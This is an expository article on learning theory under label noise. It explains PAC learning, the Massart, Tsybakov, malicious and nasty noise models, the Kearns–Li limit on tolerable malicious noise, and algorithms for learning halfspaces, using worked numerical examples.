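# Massart, Tsybakov and malicious noise, and the hardness of learning under them

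## Learning from labels that may be wrong

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can infer about an unknown rule from examples of the rule's answers, and how much data and computing time this takes. Its basic model assumes that every answer is correct. Models of label noise allow some answers to be wrong, either because the person or instrument supplying them makes mistakes or because somebody tampers with them. Researchers have proposed several such models since the mid-1980s. They differ in who chooses the errors and which parts of the data the errors can affect, and a problem that is easy in one model can be infeasible in another.

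A supervisor here means any source of labels, and a student means a learning algorithm that trains on them. A student can become more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, and each answer is right with probability 0.51. If the errors are random, a student with enough answers can get arbitrarily close to the correct rule. But it may learn almost nothing about the rule if an adversary chooses where to place the same number of errors.

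### Examples, targets and approximate correctness

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard setting in 1984, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the work that builds on it. Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, called the marginal distribution, which the student knows nothing about. The correct rule, called the target f, gives each input one of two labels. The student knows at the start only that f belongs to a concept class, which is a given set of candidate rules. An example is an input together with a label. From a sample of examples, the student must produce a hypothesis h, its own rule for labelling inputs.

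Learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis disagrees with f on a fresh input with probability at most ε. The accuracy parameter ε is needed because rare inputs may never appear in the sample, and the confidence parameter δ because the sample may happen to be very unrepresentative. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give the example of a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by sight, from travellers whose luggage is fully searched. If the service wants the official to classify 80 percent of travellers correctly, and to be 98 percent sure that one training period will achieve this, then ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

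With correct labels and a class of N rules, m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every rule that fits the sample is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For a thousand candidate rules, 55 travellers are enough for the official.

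### Halfspaces and VC dimension

Most of the results on noisy labels concern the concept class of halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that labels a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. In two dimensions, the hyperplane is a line. For example, under the rule "positive if 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 10", the point (4, 3) scores 11 and is positive, while the point (2, 5) scores 9 and is negative. A learner that doesn't know the weights can treat them as unknowns w₀, w₁, w₂, so that each example gives a linear inequality. The first point gives w₀ + 4w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 0, and the second gives w₀ + 2w₁ + 5w₂ < 0. Linear programming solves such systems quickly, but one wrong label can leave the system without a solution, and then the method returns no halfspace.

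There are infinitely many halfspaces, so ln N is useless for them, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Lines in the plane can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points allow all sixteen. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. Halfspaces in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and in d dimensions they have VC dimension d + 1. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) notes that about d/ε correctly labelled examples suffice to learn a halfspace, up to logarithmic factors.

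Whether a learner is proper can change what is feasible, so it matters for the hardness results. A proper learner must output a rule from the concept class, here a halfspace, while an improper learner may output any rule that is quick to evaluate. It is a long-standing open problem to find a linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the size of the numbers involved. Properly learning halfspaces within that kind of time bound is equivalent to solving this problem, but *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms* (2022) gives an improper learner that meets the bound. A proof that no fast proper learner exists therefore does not rule out a fast improper one.

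### Target error and label error

When labels can be wrong, "error" has two meanings. Target error is the probability that a hypothesis disagrees with the target f on a fresh input. Label error is the probability that it disagrees with the supervisor's label. The student can estimate only the label error, since it never observes f. The label error of f is called OPT, and it equals the supervisor's average error rate.

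If every label is wrong with the same probability η, a short calculation connects the two. A hypothesis disagrees with a label either because it is wrong and the label is right, or because it is right and the label is wrong. Hence

label error = (1 − η) × target error + η × (1 − target error) = η + (1 − 2η) × target error.

Suppose η = 0.45. The target then has label error 0.45, and random guessing has 0.50. A hypothesis that disagrees with the target on 30 percent of inputs has label error 0.48, only three percentage points above the best possible, even though it approximates the target poorly. When the supervisor is weak, a guarantee stated in label error can therefore sound much better than it is.

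Diochnos (2026) stresses in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that, in this case, the hypothesis with the lower label error also has the lower target error. This ranking can fail if the chance of a wrong label varies from input to input. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, both truly positive. Input a turns up with probability 0.1 and gets the wrong label 60 percent of the time, and input b turns up with probability 0.9 and gets the wrong label 48 percent of the time. The target's label error is 0.06 + 0.432 = 0.492. The rule that calls a negative and b positive has a lower label error, 0.04 + 0.432 = 0.472, so more data will only make the student more likely to choose this wrong rule. The supervisor is right more than half the time on average, but the ranking fails because the supervisor is wrong more often than right on input a.

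### Random classification noise

Random classification noise, defined by Angluin and Laird, is the mildest of the standard models. Each example's label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the input and of every other label. The rate η must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels carry no information about the target, and above 1/2 each label is more likely to be wrong than right.

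No rule need fit a noisy sample perfectly, so the student looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. By the formula above, a rule with target error ε has a label error ε(1 − 2η) higher than the target's. The sample has to be large enough to make that gap visible for every bad rule at once, and Angluin and Laird show that

m = 2 / (ε² (1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ)

examples suffice. If η is the noise bound and γ = 1/2 − η the supervisor's edge over a coin, then 1 − 2η = 2γ, so halving the edge quadruples the sample. The customs official who needed 55 travellers with perfect searches needs about 57,600 by this bound when searches are right 55 percent of the time, and about 1.4 million when they are right 51 percent of the time. (These figures are sufficient rather than necessary. Laird later replaced the 1/ε² by 1/ε.)

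The student also doesn't need to know the noise rate η in advance. The target's label error is exactly η and no rule has a lower error, so the smallest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels in a large sample estimates η. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses that η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing a larger sample at each step, and stops when the smallest observed disagreement rate is safely below the guess.

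Enough labels from a supervisor with any fixed edge over chance, however small, determine the target to any accuracy. The number needed grows as the inverse square of the edge.

### Enough data and enough time

That bound covers the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Trying every rule in a class can take time exponential in the dimension. An algorithm is called fast, or efficient, if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η).

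Minimising disagreements is hard even for simple rules. Angluin and Laird prove this for rules that are an AND of some of n yes-or-no variables, by encoding the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest vertices of a network that touch every edge. Each vertex becomes a positive example with its own variable off and all others on. Each edge becomes n + 1 identical negative examples with the variables of both its endpoints off. A rule that gets the negatives right must include the variable of at least one endpoint of every edge, and it misclassifies one positive example for each variable it includes. The variables in the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore form a smallest cover. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

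This applies to only one method, though, and the same paper learns these ANDs quickly by testing the variables separately, without solving the minimisation. Parity rules, which report whether the number of ones among some hidden subset of n bits is odd, seem harder to learn from noisy labels. With correct labels, a student finds the subset by solving linear equations. With random classification noise, the mildest kind, a number of examples proportional to n still determines the subset at any fixed accuracy and noise rate. But according to Servedio, the fastest known algorithm takes time 2^O(n/log n), and the common belief is that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

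Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that learns halfspaces under random classification noise for every marginal distribution and any noise rate below 1/2. Cohen soon followed with a proper learner, and Dunagan and Vempala with a simpler and faster one, according to *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019).

Kearns observed that many learning algorithms need only approximate averages over the data, never an individual example. He called these statistical query algorithms, and the method of Blum and his colleagues can be written as one. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* shows how to correct these averages when labels are noisy. Suppose that, among inputs where the label determines whether a property holds, it holds with probability p when labels are correct. If each label is flipped with probability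 η, the property holds with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. The learner can estimate p by measuring the noisy value, subtracting η and dividing by 1 − 2η. This correction requires η to be the same for all inputs. If η varies in an unknown way, there is no single correction to apply.

*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) presents strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even halfspaces from close to the minimum number of examples, including when no input lies near the separating hyperplane.

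### Adversarial label noise, and where the other models sit

Adversarial label noise is among the harshest of the models that leave inputs unchanged. An adversary who knows the target and the marginal distribution chooses which labels are wrong, limited only by the total fraction of wrong labels. The literature also calls this the agnostic model, because it amounts to assuming nothing about how labels relate to inputs, so the usual goal is a label error of at most OPT + ε.

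A student can meet that goal and still be wrong about the target on most inputs. Take two rules that disagree on 90 percent of inputs, and let the adversary make half of the labels on those inputs wrong at random. Each label there is then equally likely to be right or wrong, whichever rule is the target. Both rules have label error 0.45, and the student cannot tell them apart with any amount of data. A student that outputs the wrong rule meets the agnostic goal exactly but has a target error of 0.9. This supervisor was right 55 percent of the time, as often as the supervisor from whom the customs official could learn. For halfspaces under an arbitrary marginal distribution, fast algorithms also appear unable to achieve even a label error slightly better than guessing, as *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) summarises.

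The remaining models limit the adversary in other ways.

| Model | Who chooses the errors | Can inputs change? | What has a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Nobody: the same biased coin for every label | No | The single flip probability, below 1/2 |
| Massart noise | An adversary sets a flip probability for each input, then a coin decides | No | The flip probability at every input, at most η < 1/2 |
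| Tsybakov noise | As for Massart noise, but flip probabilities may approach 1/2 | No | The probability of inputs whose flip probability is close to 1/2 |
| Adversarial label noise | An adversary picks the wrong labels | No | The total fraction of wrong labels |
| Malicious noise | A coin picks the examples, and an adversary rewrites them | Yes, together with the label | The probability β that the adversary gets to replace an example |

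Among the models that corrupt only labels, random classification noise is Massart noise with equal flip probabilities, Massart noise satisfies Tsybakov's condition, and all three are cases of adversarial label noise. An algorithm that achieves a given label error in a harsher model therefore achieves it in the milder ones too, and a hardness result for a milder model also holds for the harsher ones. Despite its name, what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise is related to Massart noise, because the adversary decides whether to flip a label when a coin toss allows it but never changes the input.

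Malicious noise in the strict sense is outside the nesting. Random coin flips decide which examples the adversary may replace, but the adversary can put anything in their place. Because of this freedom, a noise rate of about ε is enough to prevent any learner from getting its error below ε, however much data and computing time it has.

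## Malicious noise and the Kearns–Li limit

Under malicious noise at rate β, an adversary can replace each example, independently with probability β, with any input and label. The other examples are correct, but the learner cannot tell which ones they are. Valiant proposed the model in 1985, and Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* established a limit on how much of this noise any learner can tolerate. Kearns and Li were concerned with faulty teachers and equipment, whose errors may be rare but do not follow a convenient pattern.

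The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target, the marginal distribution and the learning algorithm's current internal state. It does not know the algorithm's future coin flips or the correct examples still to come. Kearns and Li impose this restriction only for convenience. Without it, the adversary can alter a fixed fraction β of the whole sample, for example in one burst while a transmitter is failing.

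The student's goal is still a low target error, so every error rate below is a target error. (Sloan's "malicious misclassification noise" is a different model: it is Massart noise under another name.)

### Two targets that produce the same data

Kearns and Li give the learner two sources, one for positive and one for negative examples. Each source has its own distribution, and malicious noise at rate β affects both. A hypothesis is good if it mislabels less than a fraction ε of the true positives and less than a fraction ε of the true negatives.

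Their theorem applies to any concept class that contains two suitably different rules, c₁ and c₂. There must be an input u that is positive only under c₁, an input v that is positive under both, an input w that is positive only under c₂, and an input x that is positive under neither. Halfspaces in the plane meet this condition, because two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, one for each input. For every such class, no algorithm can guarantee a good hypothesis, whatever its data and computing time, unless

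β < ε/(1 + ε).

Roughly, a student who wants 90 percent accuracy needs a source with less than 10 percent malicious noise.

The proof uses what Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions. An induced distribution is the distribution of the examples the student receives after the adversary's replacements. The method is to choose the clean distributions and the adversary's behaviour so that two different targets induce the same distribution.

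Suppose first that the target is c₁. The positive source draws u with probability ε and v with probability 1 − ε, and the negative source draws w with probability ε and x with probability 1 − ε. Whenever the adversary gets to replace an example, it returns w from the positive source and u from the negative source.

If the target is c₂, u and w swap roles. The positive source draws w with probability ε and v otherwise, and the negative source draws u with probability ε and x otherwise. The adversary inserts u among the positives and w among the negatives. The student then receives the following data.

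| Source | Input | Probability if the target is c₁ | Probability if the target is c₂ | Both, at ε = 0.1 and β = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | u | (1 − β)ε | β | 1/11 |
| Positive | v | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | 9/11 |
| Positive | w | β | (1 − β)ε | 1/11 |
| Negative | u | β | (1 − β)ε | 1/11 |
| Negative | w | (1 − β)ε | β | 1/11 |
| Negative | x | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | 9/11 |

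The two targets give identical columns when β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 1/11. The student then sees u and w equally often from each source, so nothing in the data favours c₁ over c₂.

A hypothesis that labels u negative is wrong on a fraction ε of the positives if the target is c₁. One that labels u positive is wrong on a fraction ε of the negatives if the target is c₂. So no hypothesis is good for both targets, and an algorithm that finds a good hypothesis with probability 1 − δ when the target is c₁ must fail with probability at least 1 − δ when the target is c₂. If β is above ε/(1 + ε), the adversary returns correct examples some of the time, which lowers the effective rate to ε/(1 + ε).

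This adversary uses few of the powers that the definition allows. It never looks at the learner's state, and it always inserts the same input into a given source, so keeping the learning algorithm secret would not raise the limit.

Diochnos gives a version with a single source and only two inputs, which shows more clearly why changing inputs is so powerful. Both rules agree on input a, which has probability 1 − ε, and disagree on input b, which has probability ε. The adversary always sends b with the wrong label, so all of the errors fall on the only input where the rules disagree. At ε = 0.1 and β = 1/11, b makes up 2/11 of the sample, about 18 percent instead of its natural 10 percent, and half of its labels are wrong. If the adversary could only flip labels, each with probability β, then just one in eleven of b's labels would be wrong, and the student could go by the majority.

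### Hypotheses that flip coins

The proof assumes that a hypothesis always gives the same input the same label. The theorem's constant does not hold if a hypothesis can flip coins to label an input, with its error averaged over the flips, although Kearns and Li say that all of their results still hold in that case. In their construction, one such hypothesis labels v and x correctly and flips a fair coin for u and w. Whichever target is correct, it mislabels a fraction ε/2 of the positives and ε/2 of the negatives, so it is good for both.

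Coin flips during training would not have the same effect. An algorithm that outputs c₁ or c₂ at random still picks the wrong one for a given source half the time, and that concept misclassifies a fraction ε of the source's examples.

Doubling the probabilities of u and w from ε to 2ε repairs the proof. The data then become identical at β = 2ε/(1 + 2ε), and guessing with a fair coin gives an error of exactly ε. A biased coin gives a larger error under one of the two targets. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues studied such randomised hypotheses in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999). According to Blanc's *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), they proved that no randomised hypothesis can guarantee an error below ½ · β/(1 − β). The best guarantee for a deterministic hypothesis is about β/(1 − β), twice as much. Kearns and Li's remark is therefore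 right about the order of the limit but off by a factor of up to two, at least when a single source supplies all the examples.

| Error wanted, ε | β must be below (deterministic hypothesis) | β must be below (randomised hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 | 1/51 ≈ 0.0196 |
| 0.1 | 1/11 ≈ 0.0909 | 1/6 ≈ 0.1667 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 ≈ 0.3333 | 1/2 |

The last row shows how much this distinction matters. If an adversary controls a third of the data, no student can guarantee a deterministic rule that beats a coin. A randomised hypothesis can still have an error close to 1/4, and it stays at least slightly better than a coin until the adversary controls half of the data. A supervisor who is right 51 percent of the time might correspond to an adversary who controls 49 percent of the data, which is well above the first threshold and just below the second.

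Blanc also shows that the gap comes entirely from inputs that appear repeatedly in the data. If no single input has a noticeable probability, the student can flip the coin for every input in advance and keep the results, which gives a deterministic rule with about the same error as the randomised one.

### What enough data can achieve

A student with unlimited computing time can reach the deterministic limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With a single source, the target fits every correct example, so it disagrees with at most a fraction β of a large sample. A rule with error ε disagrees with at least a fraction (1 − β)ε, even if it fits every example the adversary sends. The target therefore has fewer disagreements than any such rule as long as β < (1 − β)ε, or equivalently β < ε/(1 + ε).

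Kearns and Li prove this kind of result with an explicit sample size for β below ε/4. They accept any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the examples from each source. The target passes this test with high probability, because fewer than a fraction ε/4 of the examples are corrupt on average. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε or more of the positives disagrees with a random example from the positive source with probability at least 3ε/4. The chance that it passes the test on m examples is at most e^(−εm/24), so for a class of N rules

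m = (24/ε) × (ln N + ln(2/δ))

examples from each source are enough. The customs official with a thousand candidate rules, who needed 55 travellers when every label was correct, now needs about 1,400 smugglers and 1,400 honest travellers, if an adversary controls less than 5 percent of each. That is a modest price for protection against errors of any form.

The sample has to grow much faster as β approaches the limit. Let Δ be the remaining gap, ε/(1 + ε) − β, and let d be the VC dimension of the class. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that any learner needs on the order of

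ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, leaving out logarithmic factors. The conference version of their work, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, shows that this can't be improved much in general, since one algorithm matches it on the class of all subsets of d elements. It also shows that minimising disagreements is wasteful near the limit, where it needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples. For a class of VC dimension 100, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.09, the general lower bound is about 230,000 examples and the one for minimising disagreements is about 12 million. (Both figures leave out constants.)

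The randomised limit took longer to reach. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached it with samples larger than the whole set of possible inputs, which amounts to memorising the data. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they could only reduce the error to 6/7 of the deterministic optimum, and they asked whether it could be reduced to half. Blanc showed that it can, using on the order of d/α² examples to get within α of the randomised optimum.

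Blanc's method places one condition on the hypothesis for every rule c in the class. The expected number of mistakes the hypothesis makes on examples that fit c must be at most half the number of examples that don't fit c. The learner doesn't know which rule is the target, but it enforces the condition for every rule, including the target. At most about a fraction β of the sample fails to fit the target, so the expected number of mistakes on the correct examples is at most about β/2 of the sample size. Correct examples make up a fraction 1 − β of the data, so the error is at most about ½ · β/(1 − β).

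Blanc uses a minimax argument to prove that one hypothesis can meet all of these conditions together. The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of rules. In each round, it finds the rule whose condition the current hypothesis violates most and gives that rule more weight. It runs for on the order of 1/α rounds, each of which calls a subroutine that minimises disagreements. For many classes, nobody has a fast version of that subroutine, so the result shows how much data is enough but not whether the computation is feasible.

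### When the adversary cannot choose the distribution

Kearns and Li choose the marginal distribution in their proof to suit the adversary. Their two candidate targets differ only on inputs with total probability about ε, so the adversary needs few wrong examples to cancel out the correct ones there. In general, if two targets differ on a region of probability r, the adversary can make them indistinguishable once β reaches r/(1 + r). For a fixed marginal distribution, the same argument applies only if the class contains two targets that differ on a region of probability about ε.

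The limit ε/(1 + ε) doesn't apply to parity rules with inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of n bits, because no two rules are close enough for the adversary to exploit. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of the inputs, so the adversary needs a third of the data to hide the target. Below that rate, a learner that tries every parity rule finds the target exactly, however small ε is.

Knowing the marginal distribution does not by itself remove the limit. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the rules are halfspaces. Tilting a hyperplane slightly gives a second halfspace that disagrees with the first on a region of small probability, say 2ε. Every hypothesis is wrong on at least half of that region under one of the two targets, so an error below ε still requires β < 2ε/(1 + 2ε). This is at most about twice the limit for arbitrary distributions. Removing the limit altogether also requires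 an assumption that rules out the tilted hyperplane, such as a margin that keeps all inputs away from the target's boundary.

### Fast algorithms

Kearns and Li show how to turn any fast noise-free learner into one that tolerates a little malicious noise. If the learner needs s examples, a single run has a reasonable chance of drawing no corrupted examples as long as the noise rate β is at most about (ln s)/s. The new algorithm runs the learner on the order of s² times and keeps the hypothesis that disagrees least with further noisy data. For halfspaces, s is about d/ε, so the method tolerates a noise rate of about ε/d, or roughly one corrupted example in a thousand in 100 dimensions with ε = 0.1.

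For some classes, speed costs almost nothing. Symmetric rules label a string of n bits according to how many of the bits are ones. For each possible count, the student can tally the positive and negative examples that have it and go with the majority. This takes very little time and tolerates β up to ε/8, a constant factor below the limit. (It has to use both kinds of example. With positive examples alone, no algorithm at all can tolerate a rate of ε/(n − 1).)

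Simple AND rules seem to be harder. Kearns and Li prove that a fast proper learner for them that came close to the limit would give a better approximation algorithm for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements using given sets with the least total weight. At the time, nobody had improved on the simple greedy method for set cover.

In *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Shen (2025) describes two lines of progress beyond ε/d for halfspaces. One makes assumptions about the marginal distribution of the inputs. For inputs uniform on a sphere, Kalai and colleagues reached a noise rate of about ε/d^(1/4) in 2005. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio reached about ε²/log(d/ε) for the same distribution and ε³/log²(d/ε) for isotropic log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function,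 as it is for Gaussians, and isotropic if it has mean zero and unit variance in every direction. The 2009 rates depend only logarithmically on the dimension, but their extra powers of ε mean they tolerate less noise than ε/d when the target error is small and the dimension is moderate.

Awasthi, Balcan and Long removed both limitations in 2017. Their algorithm tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε for every isotropic log-concave distribution. It repeatedly reduces the weight of examples that look like outliers while narrowing its search for the target hyperplane. The Gaussian example above shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, so for these distributions an efficient learner can tolerate about as much malicious noise as one with unlimited computation.

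The other line of work assumes a margin ρ and nothing else about the distribution. In 2003, Servedio tolerated a noise rate proportional to ερ using smooth boosting, which combines many weak rules without giving any single example much weight. Long and Servedio later improved this by a factor of √log(1/ρ), and proved that algorithms that only minimise a convex substitute for the number of mistakes cannot do better than order ερ. In 2020, Talwar combined a margin with log-concave assumptions and reached a rate proportional to ρ, which no longer depends directly on ε.

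Shen's own theorem, under a similar combination, is the first to allow a constant rate. It covers halfspaces whose hyperplane passes through the origin, and it has these conditions:

- The clean inputs come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions. Each has variance at most 1/d in every direction and a mean within 2ρ of the origin.
- Every correct example lies at least ρ from the target's hyperplane, where ρ ≥ 16 log(2/ε)/√d.
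- The noise rate β is at most 2⁻³², and ε is below 2/3.

Given 2¹⁷ · d · log⁴(8d/(εδ)) examples, the algorithm then runs in polynomial time and finds a halfspace with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem replaces the margin on individual examples with a similar condition on the centres of the mixture's components.

The algorithm first weights the examples so that the weighted data do not vary too much in any direction, which limits how far the adversary's examples can pull the result. It then minimises a weighted hinge loss, which penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the hyperplane or too close to it. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the hyperplane balance. If the halfspace misclassified a typical input, the many correct examples near that input would pull harder than the adversary's examples, so the hyperplane could not be at the minimum.

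A constant noise rate is possible here because the conditions rule out small regions of disagreement. Each component of the mixture has probability at least 1/64 and lies well to one side of the hyperplane. Two halfspaces that both satisfy the margin condition must therefore agree on all of a component or disagree on all of it, so the adversary has no region of disagreement of probability ε to exploit.

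The conditions are demanding, however. At ε = 0.01, the margin must be at least 85 times the standard deviation of a component. The proven noise rate of 2⁻³² is about one example in four billion, so it exceeds the Kearns–Li limit only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shen made little effort to optimise the constant, but says this approach cannot bring it anywhere near 1/2. The theorem allows very little noise, and is important mainly because the rate does not shrink as the student asks for more accuracy.

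### Nasty noise

Under malicious noise, chance determines which examples the adversary can corrupt. In the nasty noise model, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary chooses them after seeing a complete, correct sample of n examples, and can change their inputs and labels at will. The number of corrupted examples has the same distribution as under malicious noise, which is binomial with n trials and success probability β.

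A nasty adversary can remove evidence as well as add it. Suppose two targets differ only on a single input of probability 2β. The adversary can mislabel half of that input's occurrences, so the student sees both labels equally often. Any deterministic rule then has error at least 2β under one of the targets, compared with about β/(1 − β) under malicious noise. To keep the student from guaranteeing error below ε = 0.1, a nasty adversary needs to corrupt only 5 percent of the data, while a malicious one needs about 9 percent.

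Blanc proves that randomised hypotheses also help here, lowering the best possible error from 2β to 1.5β if the learner must handle any marginal distribution, and to β if the learner knows the distribution. Knowing the distribution helps because inputs that appear too often are a sign of corruption, whatever their labels. A large enough sample of clean, unlabelled inputs can serve the same purpose.

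These figures assume unlimited computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two models for fast algorithms. When the student has to succeed for every marginal distribution, they find that the models are nearly equivalent. Any polynomial-time learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate β can be converted into a polynomial-time learner that reaches error

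1.01 × (ε(1 − β) + β)

under nasty noise at the same rate. A learner with error 0.10 at β = 0.05, for example, becomes one with error just under 0.15. Blanc's later bounds show that the added β is unavoidable in general, because the conversion turns the best possible error for malicious noise, ½ · β/(1 − β), into exactly 1.5β, apart from the factor of 1.01.

The result is very different when the marginal distribution is fixed. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and which most of cryptography requires. For any number r, however large, they construct a class of rules on uniformly random bits and a constant noise rate β. A polynomial-time algorithm learns this class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate β, but no polynomial-time algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at the much lower rate β/r.

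Their algorithm for the malicious case uses contradictions. If the same input appears with both labels, the adversary must have supplied at least one of the two examples, which helps show which parts of the data to distrust. Many learning algorithms never use this information. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples if adding the same input with both labels never changes its output. For instance, statistical query algorithms that use only averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input ignore contradictory examples, because the two examples cancel.

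For algorithms of this kind, the gap between malicious and nasty noise shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate. If one of them succeeds under malicious noise at rate β, there is a fast learner with almost the same error under nasty noise at rate cβ, for any constant c < 1/2. This is because a malicious adversary can use two corrupted examples to imitate a nasty adversary replacing one example. The first contradicts the example being replaced, which imitates removing it, and the second is the replacement. Blanc and colleagues also prove, again assuming one-way functions exist, that the factor of two is necessary.

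## Massart noise and what its labels reveal

Under Massart noise, the supervisor gives input x the correct label f(x) with probability 1 − η(x) and the opposite label with probability η(x), independently of every other example. The adversary can choose any function η(x) that never exceeds the noise bound η, which is below 1/2. The student may know the bound, but it doesn't know the target, the marginal distribution or the flip probability of any input. Diochnos motivates the model with human experts, who find some inputs harder to label than others. The target's label error, OPT, is the average of η(x), so it can be far below η if most inputs are rarely mislabeled.

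The model arose more than once. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Vapnik studied a very similar definition in 1982, and Sloan and Rivest worked with an equivalent one from 1988 onwards under the name "malicious misclassification noise". If the adversary gets a chance to flip each label with probability η, and takes it with probability q(x), then the label of x is wrong with probability η × q(x), which can be anything from 0 to η. (Diochnos also lets the adversary's choices depend on earlier examples, in which case the examples are no longer independent.)

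The current name comes from *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* by Massart and Nédélec (2006), who arrived at the model from statistics. With n examples and a class of VC dimension d, the best guarantee on how far a student's label error exceeds OPT is about √(d/n) if the noise can take any form, and about d/n if all labels are correct. Massart and Nédélec noticed that the worst cases for noisy labels had flip probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2, and studied what happens when those cases are excluded. They required |2p(x) − 1| ≥ h at every input, where p(x) is the probability that the label is positive. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, write the same condition as |p(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ, where γ is the supervisor's edge, so h = 2γ = 1 − 2η. The 2006 definition also allows h = 0, where some labels may be no better than coin flips.

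### Why less noise can be harder

A Massart adversary can only make the labels more accurate than they would be under random classification noise at rate η. Sloan proved that this does not harm a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels. Diochnos presents the argument, which starts with a uniformly noisy sample and lets the adversary correct some of the flipped labels. Each correction removes one of the target's disagreements. A rule that agrees with the target on that input also loses one disagreement, while a rule that differs from the target there gains one. The target's lead over any other rule therefore stays the same or grows by two with each correction.

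A sample large enough for uniform noise is therefore also large enough for Massart noise with the same bound. The customs official whose searches were right 51 percent of the time needed about 1.4 million travellers, and that number is still enough if some searches become more reliable.

The trouble is that many fast algorithms for random classification noise rely on corrected averages instead, and the correction (subtract η, then divide by 1 − 2η) needs a uniform noise rate. Suppose that some simple feature of the inputs matches the target 95 percent of the time, and a student wants to discover this from labels with η = 0.49. If the noise is uniform, the feature matches the labels with probability

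0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.509,

and the correction gives (0.509 − 0.49)/0.02 = 0.95, as it should.

If the adversary removes all noise from the 5 percent of inputs where the feature and the target differ, the feature never matches the label there, and the overall match rate falls to 0.95 × 0.51 = 0.4845. The correction then gives (0.4845 − 0.49)/0.02 = −0.275, which cannot be a probability. The supervisor's accuracy has risen from 51 percent to about 53 percent, but the student would now conclude that the feature is negatively correlated with the target.

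The student can't easily measure the noise bound either, because the lowest disagreement rate of any rule now estimates OPT instead of η. OPT is 0.4655 in this example but could be close to zero under the same noise bound, so the student can't infer from a low value how unreliable the labels are on the hardest inputs.

### From label error to target error

The labels still determine the target, and a short calculation shows why. Take any hypothesis h. At an input where h agrees with the target, both disagree with the supervisor's label with probability η(x). At an input where they differ, h disagrees with the label whenever the label is correct, which happens with probability 1 − η(x), while the target disagrees with it with probability η(x). The difference is 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

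label error of h − OPT = E[(1 − 2η(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}],

where the indicator 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)} is 1 if h and the target differ at x, and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the excess label error of h. Massart and Nédélec use this identity throughout their analysis.

The factor 1 − 2η(x) is at least 2γ and at most 1, so

2γ × target error ≤ excess label error ≤ target error.

Dividing the first inequality by 2γ gives the main guarantee:

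target error ≤ excess label error / (2γ).

A hypothesis with no excess label error must therefore agree with the target except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. With enough data, the student can estimate label error to any precision, so the labels identify the target whenever the edge is positive. This guarantee does not hold under malicious noise or adversarial label noise. It also does not cover Angluin and Laird's two-input example, because the noise bound must hold at every input and one of the two had the wrong label more often than not.

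However, the guarantee is weak when the edge γ is small. With γ = 0.01, an excess label error of 0.001 ensures a target error of at most 5 percent, but an excess of 0.02 gives only the trivial bound of 100 percent.

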